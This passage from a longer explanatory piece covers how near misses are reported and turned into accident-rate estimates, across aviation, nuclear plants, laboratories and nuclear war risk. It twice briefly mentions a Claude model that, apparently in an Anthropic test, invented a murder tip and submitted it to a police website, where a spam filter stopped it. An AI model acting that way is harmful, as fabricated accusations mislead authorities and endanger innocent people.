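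Fear discourages reporting. Kioulepoglou and colleagues interviewed pilots operating in Greece, who said that blame, stigma and worries about their careers kept people from reporting. Such worries will vary between airlines and countries, so an airline may have few reports because its pilots fly safely or because they are afraid to report. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analysed 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots and found that the frequency of reports depended on the type of error behind the incident, so voluntary reports don't reliably show even how common each cause is relative to the others.

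Some events are reported nearly every time. A study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. At least ten other reporting systems supplemented the main one. A bird strike often leaves a dent or a dead bird and is rarely the pilot's fault, which probably explains much of why it is reported more often than a misheard clearance.

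### Asking everyone, and measuring instead

NASA tried to estimate incident rates by surveying pilots directly. From April 2001 to December 2004, it asked more than 29,000 pilots how many hours and flights they had flown and how many incidents they had seen, which in principle was enough to calculate rates. But the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that nobody should use the results for rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

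Some of the exposure figures were implausible. The National Academies, the Council's parent body, found that some airline pilots claimed between 300 and 650 flights in 60 days, which at the upper end is nearly eleven flights a day without a day off. Many of the incident counts were implausible too. Even a survey that corrects for who chooses to report can fail because people remember badly or misread the question.

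Recorded flight tracks avoid both problems. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA's database of near-collisions reported by flight crews held 30 reports from that airport, according to NPR's *FAA data shows 30 near misses at Reagan Airport* (2025). But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft from October 2021 to December 2024, in 944,179 commercial operations, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

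That is about 16 events per 1,000 operations. According to FlightGlobal, a close-proximity event here meant that two aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, so most of these events would not have alarmed anybody. In 85 cases, or about 9 per 100,000 operations, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The 30 crew reports cover a different period and use a different definition, so dividing 30 by 85 would not give the share that pilots reported.

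The number of near misses also depends on the distance used to define them. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the NTSB's analysis of FAA data on two helicopter routes from January 2018 to February 2025, which found 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet.

Pilots and controllers had good reason not to report most of these encounters, because aircraft routinely flew close together at the airport. Helicopter crews regularly asked permission to keep clear of airliners by sight. The controllers' collision alert was audible during 18 of their radio transmissions in the half-hour before the accident, and Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, cited research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts. A system that relies on people to report what seems unsafe to them will miss dangers they are used to.

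NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems.

### Reports that nuclear companies must file

Since 1984, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule has listed the events that companies licensed to run nuclear power reactors must report in a "licensee event report". These events include an unplanned automatic shutdown, operation outside the plant's technical limits, and a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. Many are near misses, and the company must report them even if the backup worked.

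Each written event report that a nuclear plant's operator sends to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to describe what happened, its cause, how serious it could have been, what the company has done about it and any similar earlier events at the plant. The NRC publishes the reports with the plants' names and uses them to estimate how close individual events came to damaging a reactor core.

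The exposure figure is good because a reactor is either running or not, and the company logs the hours. One of the NRC's standard measures is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about 80% of a year. If a reactor ran for 8,000 hours and shut down unexpectedly twice, its rate is

2 ÷ 8,000 × 7,000 = 1.75

Counting unplanned shutdowns per hour of operation prevents a nuclear plant that was closed for repairs half the year from looking safe merely because it had few hours in which to fail. These shutdowns are also almost certain to be detected, because a large power station cannot disconnect from the grid unnoticed.

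Even these counts are not consistent over time, because the 1984 rule excluded many isolated equipment failures that companies had previously reported. A chart that spans that year therefore reflects the change in reporting requirements. The reports are also less informative about motives than a pilot's anonymous account, because a company writing to its regulator under its own name knows that journalists and lawyers may read the report and has good reason to word it carefully.

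A legal duty does not guarantee a report either. In June 1999, control rods slipped out of place during an inspection at the Shika nuclear plant in Japan, and a chain reaction ran for about 15 minutes in a reactor that was supposed to be shut down. The plant's operator, Hokuriku Electric, concealed this until March 2007. Any count of Japanese reactor incidents made in the meantime was too low, and nobody outside the company could have known this.

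### The INES scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, rates how serious an event was. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Events with no safety significance are rated 0. Levels 1 to 3 are called "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 "accidents". Each step is meant to represent a roughly tenfold increase in severity.

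INES raters consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers. An event's level is the highest rating it receives on any of the three. An event that only removed safety layers cannot go above level 3, however close it came to disaster. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC rated it 3. The cap is defensible for a scale used to inform the public about how much harm was done, but it means that near misses of very different severity can receive the same rating.

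The scale also cannot distinguish between the worst accidents, because it stops at 7. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, although Japan's regulator estimated in April 2011 that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) compared INES levels with the financial cost of nuclear accidents and calculated that Fukushima would need a level of 10 or 11 to be consistent with the other accidents. Cost is a debatable measure of severity, since it depends on land prices and on how many people a government decides to evacuate, but the paper's objection to a scale with a maximum level applies whatever the measure.

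Governments also rate their own events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), often before they know the facts. Japan gave Fukushima a provisional 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 six days later and did not raise it to 7 until 12 April. The IAEA's manual advises against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly because countries differ in which minor events they report. A count of a country's level 1 events would therefore mostly reflect how willing it is to report them.

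### Laboratory infections and escapes

The Federal Select Agent Program covers American laboratories that work with pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous, such as anthrax and Ebola. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it with the Department of Agriculture. A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release, and a "release" includes any event that exposes a worker or lets the agent out of its primary container or safety cabinet. A spill on the laboratory floor can therefore count even if nothing leaves the room.

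Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, counted 727 reports to the CDC between 2004 and 2010, 639 of releases and 88 of losses. Eleven workers were known to have been infected, about one for every 58 reported releases, and none died. "Release" in these reports therefore means something far from the everyday sense of a germ escaping into a city.

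This record can support a rough rate because the government knows which laboratories are registered. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) calculated a risk of at least 0.2% per laboratory per year from four infections in high-containment laboratories over fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years. The virologist Ron Fouchier objected that an average over many laboratories does not apply to his own, which had extra safeguards. He was right that the average hides differences between laboratories, but four infections are far too few to show how much safer any one laboratory is.

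Some laboratories have failed to report incidents. A worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent in 2006, and the university did not report it until a campaign group requested its records the following year. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Federal law keeps most details of individual laboratories' reports from the public, so outsiders cannot easily notice such omissions.

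No such register covers the whole world. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (*The Lancet Microbe*, 2024), Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports and found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. About half of the infections were with one *Salmonella* strain. Many of those probably come from American outbreaks, because in 2010 and 2011 alone the CDC linked 109 *Salmonella* cases to teaching and clinical laboratories. The CDC could make that link because American health departments routinely compare the genetic fingerprints of *Salmonella* samples. In a country that doesn't do this, the same cases would have looked like ordinary stomach illnesses.

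Turning 309 infections into a worldwide rate requires the number of relevant laboratories and the share of infections that get published, and nobody knows either. The 309 infections over 22 years come to about 14 a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has between 10,000 and 100,000 relevant laboratories and that between 1% and 50% of infections get published. There would then be between 28 and 1,400 infections a year, and the rate would be between one per 3,600 laboratory-years and one per 7. A government could not use so wide a range to decide whether to worry.

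Severity varies just as much. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria in its exhaust air, and more than 10,000 people tested positive. That one escape caused over thirty times as many infections as the 309 laboratory infections in the review.

Canada shows that better national figures are possible. Since 2015 it has required licensed laboratories to report incidents that may have exposed someone to a pathogen, and it publishes the number of incidents per 100 licences. Licences are a crude measure of how much laboratory work is done, since one may cover a single room or much of a university, but the rate lets the government compare one year with the next. Searching journals for incidents does not allow that comparison.

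### Choosing between explanations and rates

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine deters the people who know most about what went wrong from reporting it. NASA's system receives detailed reports because it has no power to punish. The reports describe confusing charts, tired crews and misunderstood instructions that no regulator would have thought to put on a list, but they can't be used to determine how common these problems are.

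A mandatory reporting system can show how often an event happens if the rule defines the event precisely, the event is hard to hide, and someone records the exposure, such as hours of operation. Unplanned reactor shutdowns meet all three conditions. Laboratory infections meet at most the first, since a worker may not know where an illness came from and an employer may prefer not to ask. A mandatory system also needs a list of reportable events set in advance, so a new kind of failure can go uncounted until someone changes the rule.

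An industry can collect both automatic recordings and reports from staff, as aviation does. In 1974, flight tracks could have shown the FAA how often airliners were descending too low on the way into Dulles, but only the crews could have explained that they thought the controller had told them to descend.

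## How near misses are turned into an accident probability

A count of low approaches at Dulles gives the chance of a crash only if the analyst also knows what share of them end in one. Suppose every accident begins with one of several types of precursor. If the first type happens r₁ times a year, and a fraction p₁ of those events go on to become accidents, that type produces r₁ × p₁ accidents a year. Adding up all the types gives

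accident rate = (r₁ × p₁) + (r₂ × p₂) + (r₃ × p₃) + …

The formula is useful because precursors are much more common than accidents, so an analyst can often count them. The second factor is harder to estimate, but an analyst can usually break it into smaller steps, some of which may also have happened.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had no fatal accident until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on runway debris in Paris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The engineer Martin Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the first two steps, a burst tyre and a ruptured tank, had already happened repeatedly in the fleet. Concorde's tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank.

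French investigators put Concorde's tyre failures at about one in 1,500 flights. Roughly one failure in ten made a tank leak, or one flight in 15,000. Before the crash nobody could have counted how often such a leak led to a fire or such a fire to a crash, but engineers could have estimated both from other jets. If they had guessed that one leak in ten would cause a fire and one fire in two would cause a crash, they would have predicted one crash in 300,000 flights from this cause alone. That was a few times worse than the whole accident rate of ordinary airliners, and a good reason to fit stronger tyres and line the tanks, which the airlines did after the crash.

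### From a broken generator to a melted core

The NRC has done this calculation for American reactors since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which defines an accident as damage to the reactor core. Analysts run each reported event through a computer model of the plant, which covers the ways its core could overheat and how often each pump, valve and generator fails. They mark whatever broke as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure probability, and calculate the chance of core damage.

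NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events by one of two figures. For an event that disrupted the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, it uses the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that such an event ends in core damage. If a safety device was out of action but wasn't needed, it uses how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

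A fault of the latter kind counts as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million. The threshold for an upset can be higher, because otherwise many routine shutdowns would qualify. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" if it reaches one in a thousand. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse scored about six in a thousand on this measure, several thousand times the minimum, though it could get no more than a 3 on the international scale.

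The NRC's list for 2024 includes an emergency diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. A part had failed in the circuit that lets the generator build up voltage, and the list gives the duration as 96 days. The generator matters only if outside power fails. With round numbers chosen for illustration, the path to core damage might look like this:

- The grid fails at some point in the 96 days: 1 in 100.
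- The other emergency generators all fail too: 1 in 1,000.
- Nobody restores power before the batteries run down and the core overheats: 1 in 10.

Multiplying these together gives one in a million. The analyst then subtracts the much smaller chance of the same disaster had the generator been working. The NRC rated the real fault "white", which means it raised the chance of core damage by between one in a million and one in 100,000. For those 96 days, the reactor ran as if its yearly chance of core damage had risen by between 4 and 38 in a million.

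Most of the factors in such a calculation can be estimated from data, because plants test their generators regularly and log every failure to start. The chance that operators restore power in time depends more on judgement. Even so, precursors can correct a badly wrong theoretical estimate. The programme's first review, published in 1982 and covering 1969 to 1979, estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least thirty times the figure in the government's main theoretical study from 1975. Three incidents, including the Three Mile Island accident, accounted for most of the review's estimate, so it was rather fragile.

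Srivastava and Sah suggest measuring the chance that an AI system's failure becomes a harm as the chance that someone or something carries out the faulty output. A developer can test this by timing how fast people notice an error and stop it. The two chances are equal only if every faulty output that is carried out does harm, which isn't always the case. The Claude model that invented a murder tip, for example, submitted it, but the website's spam filter stopped it.

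### When nothing has happened yet

Sometimes there is no plant model and no accident to count, only a long quiet period. The Poisson formula gives the probability of no events in T years, at a true rate of λ a year, as e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the quiet period, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = 3.0 and λ = 3 ÷ T

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate of an event is about 3 divided by T after T years without one. If the true rate were higher, T years would pass without an event less than 5% of the time.

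The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which ended the American monopoly. In the 77 years since, nuclear-armed states have fought each other with conventional weapons, but none has used a nuclear weapon on another. The upper bound on the rate of nuclear war is therefore 3 ÷ 77, or 3.9% a year.

The bound depends on when the analyst starts counting. Hellman starts in 1955, when the two superpowers had thousands of warheads each, and that start date raises the bound to 4.2%. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) starts in 1975 because it assumes that warning systems and launch procedures have stayed roughly the same since then. Starting in 1975 would now give a bound of 5.9%.

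The 3.9% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate, because 77 quiet years are consistent with very different rates. They would have a probability of 46% if the true rate were 1% a year, and would be nearly certain if it were a thousandth of that. Seeing them should therefore only roughly double the odds of the lower rate relative to the higher one, even ignoring the fact that only survivors can do this calculation. Concluding that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3.9% would also require a starting belief about the rate, which the bound does not include.

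### What the prior contributes

In Bayesian statistics, the starting belief is a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates before looking at the data. For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which has two settings, α and β. Its density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

and its average is α ÷ β. The probability of seeing k events in T years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives λ^(α+k−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + T in place of β. So the new average is

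(α + k) ÷ (β + T)

The prior is equivalent to having already watched for β years and seen α wars. The real record adds T = 77 years and k = 0 wars.

| Starting belief about nuclear war | α | β | Average before | Average after 77 quiet years | 95% upper bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 years, firmly held | 5 | 50 | 10% | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| One every 10 years, loosely held | 1 | 10 | 10% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
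| One every 1,000 years | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| All rates equally likely | 1 | 0 | none | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard "neutral" choice | 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.6% | 2.5% |

The same 77 years leave one person at 0.09% a year and another at 3.9%, more than forty times as high. Someone who started at one war per thousand years has learned almost nothing, because 77 years is short compared with the thousand they began with. The two priors that are meant to express no opinion differ by a factor of two. A third candidate for neutrality, which treats every power of ten as equally likely, gives no answer at all until someone decides on a lowest possible rate. (The "all rates equally likely" row reproduces the rule of three, so for that prior the 95% claim is valid.)

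Under the prior in that row, another decade of peace would lower the average only from 1.3% to 1.15%. Because quiet years change the estimate so slowly, researchers are also interested in near misses. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that has so far always come up tails, and argues that it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge first, as it did in 1962.

### Hellman's chain of crises

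Hellman published his first estimate in 2008, and Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students, goes through it. He considered only a war that starts with a crisis over Cuba. He found three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, or 6% a year. They were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threats in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis, so he gave the next step a probability of one third. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this leads to full-scale war at 10% to 50% as well:

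0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

That is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman considers it a lower bound, since a war could start over something other than Cuba.

The first two factors together rest on a single observed crisis. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, give a rate of one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. Observing one crisis is compatible with an expected count anywhere between about 0.03 and 5.6, so the true rate could be five times higher or forty times lower.

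The last two factors are matters of judgement. For the chance that a crisis turns nuclear, Hellman relied on the views of people in the White House in 1962. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said about one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because neither man knew about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a fair reason to distrust them, but Kennedy didn't know about these weapons either, and Hellman concedes that Kennedy may have meant a conventional war. Using Bundy's figure would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year.

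In the later chapter, Hellman gave up the four steps, partly because fewer inputs leave less room for unconscious bias. He now puts the risk at about 1% a year by arguing that 10% is too high and 0.1% too low. The upper limit rests on data, since at 10% a year the chance of getting through the 66 years he counts without a nuclear war would be about one in a thousand. For the lower limit, he argues that at 0.1% a year the world could carry on as it is for about a thousand years. At a rate of one crisis like that of 1962 every 66 years, it would face about fifteen in that time, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He is right if each crisis has a 10% chance of doing so, which makes the chance over fifteen crises 79%, but at Bundy's estimate of 1% per crisis it is 14%.

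Hellman's estimate also changes with current events. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the nuclear risk before the war in Ukraine to pulling the trigger in Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to pulling it once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk rises from about 1% a year to 17%. Three years of war without nuclear use would not refute the higher estimate, because even at 17% a year there is a 58% chance of that outcome.

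### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. They drew a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst adds the rates of events when any one of them is enough, and multiplies by the probability of each condition when several must hold together. This is the precursor formula, with the chance that a precursor becomes an accident split into the probabilities of the separate conditions.

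The tree contains three precursors. The first is a threat assessment conference, the level that false alarms reached in 1979 and 1980. The second, which applies only in a crisis, is a routine display conference that officers cannot resolve before the leaders have to decide. The third, a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike, added little to the total.

| Input | Value | Basis |
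|---|---|---|
| Display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Russian alarm rates | Same as American | Assumption |
| Chance of a crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of one to three in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a threat assessment conference rises to a missile attack conference | Low, falling with each alarm that did not rise | Alarm counts and a prior |
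| Chance that leaders then launch, in calm times | One third on average | One case, in 1995, and a prior |
| Chance that leaders then launch, in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1 | Prior only |

The time available to resolve an alarm matters most in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed is exponentially distributed, with an average of about 3.5 minutes. If leaders have 15 minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved by then is e^(−15/3.5), or 1.4%. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves them almost no time, so nearly every alarm of this kind would still be unresolved. In the model, moving both countries' submarines far from each other's shores therefore cuts the median risk from 0.9% a year to 0.3%.

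Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The average result was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never launch outside a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. They advise giving more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to particular values.

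A rough calculation by hand shows where the calm-time half of the risk comes from. For a probability that something happens, given n chances at which it never did, Barrett and colleagues start from a uniform prior, and the average then comes out as 1 ÷ (n + 2). American officers held two threat assessment conferences a year in three of the seven years and none in the others. For two countries that averages 1.7 a year, or about 63 in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If none of the 63 became a missile attack conference, the chance that the next one does is 1/65. With a one-third chance that leaders then launch, the yearly risk is

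1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009

This is close to the half of the 2% average that comes from calm periods. If there had been half as many alarms, about 32 in all, the chance that the next one rises to the highest level would be 1/34, and the risk would be 0.86 × 1/34 × 1/3, or about 0.008. Halving the alarms barely changes the risk because it nearly doubles the estimated chance that each one escalates. In this simplified version, the risk is about 1/37 × 1/3 whatever the number of alarms, where 37 is the number of years without a missile attack conference. Barrett and colleagues found a milder effect in the full model, where cutting the alarm rate reduced the risk less than proportionally.

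The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on the one-third chance of a launch, which comes from a uniform prior and one doubtful case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. If the analyst instead assumed that leaders would launch on a false alarm one time in a hundred, the calm-time risk would fall to about 0.03% a year, and no data could show which figure was right. Barrett and colleagues also appear to use the rocket inconsistently. They treat it as equivalent to a missile attack conference when they estimate the chance of a launch, but they assume in their formula for alarms rising to that level that none ever has. Counting the rocket there too would roughly double the calm-time risk.

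As a check, Barrett and colleagues applied the rule of three to their 37 years and got an upper bound of 8% a year. Their averages are well below it, but they admit that many readers will find 8% too high to be a useful test. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's figure of 1% a year. The agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because they took their crisis rate from Hellman, and because his figure covers every route to nuclear war while theirs covers only false alarms.

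### Counting the same danger twice

The precursor formula gives the right answer only if each accident appears in the sum once. Suppose a fleet of aircraft has 100 burst tyres, ten of which puncture a fuel tank. If one burst in 200 ends in a crash, the expected number of crashes from bursts is half. If one puncture in 20 ends in a crash, the expected number from punctures is also half, but this is the same half crash counted again. An analyst who lists both as precursors and adds them up will predict twice as many crashes as they should.

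Nuclear war estimates can easily go wrong in this way, since a threat assessment conference normally starts as a display conference. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 interrelated scenarios, some with false alarms and some that begin in a crisis or a conventional war. A false alarm during a crisis could fit more than one scenario, so anyone adding up the scenarios' probabilities has to assign each possible war to exactly one of them.

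One fault can also be counted as several precursors. The NRC's list has two entries for the broken Susquehanna generator because both of the plant's reactors relied on it. That is reasonable for adding up the danger to each core, but not for counting generator failures. Similarly, investigators traced NORAD's three false alarms between 28 May and 6 June 1980 to a single chip. Treating the alarms as independent would suggest a rate of about 110 a year.

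Dependence between failures causes larger errors in the second factor, where analysts multiply probabilities. If a plant has two generators that each fail to start one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or a flood, the chance is about one in 1,000. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Multiplying the separate probabilities of losing the grid and the generators would have made that combination look almost impossible.

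Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms are as frequent in a crisis as at any other time. With their inputs, a crisis is under way only about 0.16% of the time, yet crises account for half of the estimated risk. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a bear, a lost spy plane and a test tape caused separate incidents within four days. If a crisis makes false alarms much more frequent, as well as more likely to be believed, the estimate of the risk during crises is much too low.

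Omissions also lower the sum, which covers only the precursors that someone has thought of and knows about. The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that classified files will keep any list of nuclear close calls incomplete and biased, so a better list can only help establish a lower bound on the risk. Even a lower bound requires a sound estimate of how likely each close call was to end in war. If an analyst overstates that chance, the total can be too high even if many incidents are missing.

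### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known rule for relating small mishaps to serious ones replaces all these estimates with a single fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurance company Travelers, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers have drawn this as a triangle ever since. In the precursor formula, using the 1:29:300 ratio means giving every mishap the same one-in-330 chance of causing a major injury.

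Nobody can check the figures. The safety engineer Fred Manuele, one of Heinrich's most persistent critics, searched for the underlying records and concluded that they no longer exist. It isn't clear how Heinrich counted 300 accidents that hurt nobody, since few factories in the 1920s would have recorded them. He also counted as "major" any injury reported to the insurer or the state compensation authority, so many were far from deadly.

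Applying the ratio to a mixture of accidents does more harm. Heinrich wrote about accidents of the same kind, but managers often take him to mean that cutting the total number of mishaps will cut serious accidents in proportion. For example, a factory might have 300 slips and cuts a year, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of being serious, and ten gas leaks, each with a 1 in 20 chance. It would expect 0.1 serious accidents a year from the slips and cuts and 0.5 from the leaks. Halving the slips and cuts would reduce total mishaps by 48% but expected serious accidents by only 8%. Halving the leaks would reduce total mishaps by less than 2% but expected serious accidents by 42%.

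Something like this happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005. Injury rates at BP's American refineries had been improving, and an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that the company had mistaken this for evidence that its processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, strains and cuts. The explosion happened after a tower was overfilled with flammable liquid, and preventing those injuries would not have made that less likely.

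National figures fit the same pattern. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 8.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1992 to 2.8 in 2018, a drop of more than two thirds, while the rate of fatal injuries fell by about a third. Reporting may explain some of the difference between these declines, because an employer can leave a sprained wrist out of the log much more easily than a death. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, since many workplace deaths happen in road crashes, which safer machines and dry floors don't prevent.

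Heinrich's assumption is reasonable where small and large accidents share a cause. Fewer burst tyres on Concorde, for example, would have meant fewer punctured tanks and fewer chances of a fire. At NORAD the causes differed, because most conferences began with a sensor reading or maintenance work, while the false alarms of June 1980 came from the faulty chip. Better sensors might have eliminated hundreds of conferences a year without preventing any of those alarms.

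## Whether a near miss is a sign of danger or of safety

Some people see NORAD's false alarms of June 1980 as evidence that the warning system nearly failed, because a faulty 46-cent chip twice led bomber crews to start their engines. Others see them as evidence that the system worked, because officers at every post rejected the data within minutes. Every near miss supports both readings to some extent, since something went wrong and something stopped it. How much weight each reading deserves depends on what stopped the event and how many other safeguards were still in place.

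### Updating on a near miss

A *trigger* is an event that starts the trouble, such as a burst tyre or a false alarm. The precursor formula gives the accident rate as the trigger rate times the chance that a trigger gets past every safeguard. A near miss usually raises the estimate of the trigger rate and lowers the estimate of that chance.

Suppose engineers at a chemical plant expect one dangerous pressure surge every 50 years but are unsure of that rate (a gamma prior with α = 1 and β = 50). The only safeguard is a relief valve. They think it equally likely that the valve is sound and fails one time in 100, or that it is badly made and fails half the time, so on average they expect it to fail 25.5% of the time. The accident risk is therefore 0.02 × 0.255, or 0.51% a year.

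Over the next ten years there are three surges, and the valve holds each time. The estimated surge rate rises to (1 + 3) ÷ (50 + 10), or 6.7% a year, more than three times the starting figure. To update their view of the valve with Bayes' rule, the engineers multiply the starting probability of each possibility by how likely it made the result, then divide by the total:

P(sound, given three holds) = (0.5 × 0.99³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) = 0.89

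The expected chance that the valve fails drops to 6.6%, and the accident risk becomes 0.067 × 0.066, or 0.44% a year. The evidence that surges are more likely has nearly cancelled out the evidence that the valve is more reliable. If the engineers had been certain from the start that the valve was sound, they would have learned nothing from its performance, and the three surges would have more than tripled the estimated risk.

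When there are several safeguards in a row, it matters which one stopped the trigger. Suppose there are three independent safeguards, and the engineers' knowledge of each is equivalent to seeing one failure in ten tests. The chance that all three fail is then one in 1,000. After another trigger, the estimated failure chance of each safeguard that faced it becomes 2/11 if it failed and 1/11 if it worked.

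| What stopped the trigger | Chance that all three fail next time, per 1,000 triggers |
|---|---|
| (Before the event) | 1.0 |
| The first safeguard | 0.9 |
| The second, after the first failed | 1.7 |
| The third, after the first two failed | 3.0 |
| Luck, after all three failed | 6.0 |

A near miss stopped by the first safeguard is mildly reassuring, though it provides no information about the other two. If the first two fail and only the third holds, the engineers have reason to trust the third slightly more and the others much less, and their estimate of the chance that all three fail triples. At Goldsboro in 1961, three of the bomb's four safety devices gave no protection, by Parker Jones's count. With the same starting beliefs about each device, that accident would raise the estimated chance that all four fail from 1 in 10,000 to more than 5 in 10,000, although the bomb did not explode.

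Luck belongs in a separate row because nobody can rely on it next time, but it can be hard to tell from a safeguard. For example, a police website's spam filter stopped a murder tip that a Claude model had invented. The filter did what its designers intended, but it wasn't part of Anthropic's test, and another police website might not have had one.

### Near misses that people count as successes

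People often take more comfort from a near miss than they should. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about equally after a success and a near miss, and markedly worse after a failure, even though chance separated the near miss from the failure.

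In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a riskier and a safer course of action. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group an extra paragraph about past near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. This could have been sensible if they had concluded from the near misses that the equipment was tougher than the failure data suggested. But participants mostly just felt safer, and had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

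The spacecraft decisions were hypothetical. The result also concerns a particular kind of near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) restricts the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, the bottom row of the table, so the experiments don't show that people are wrong to take comfort when a safeguard works as designed. In this later work, which included decisions about hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig, people took more risks if they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged precautions.

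### Columbia's foam

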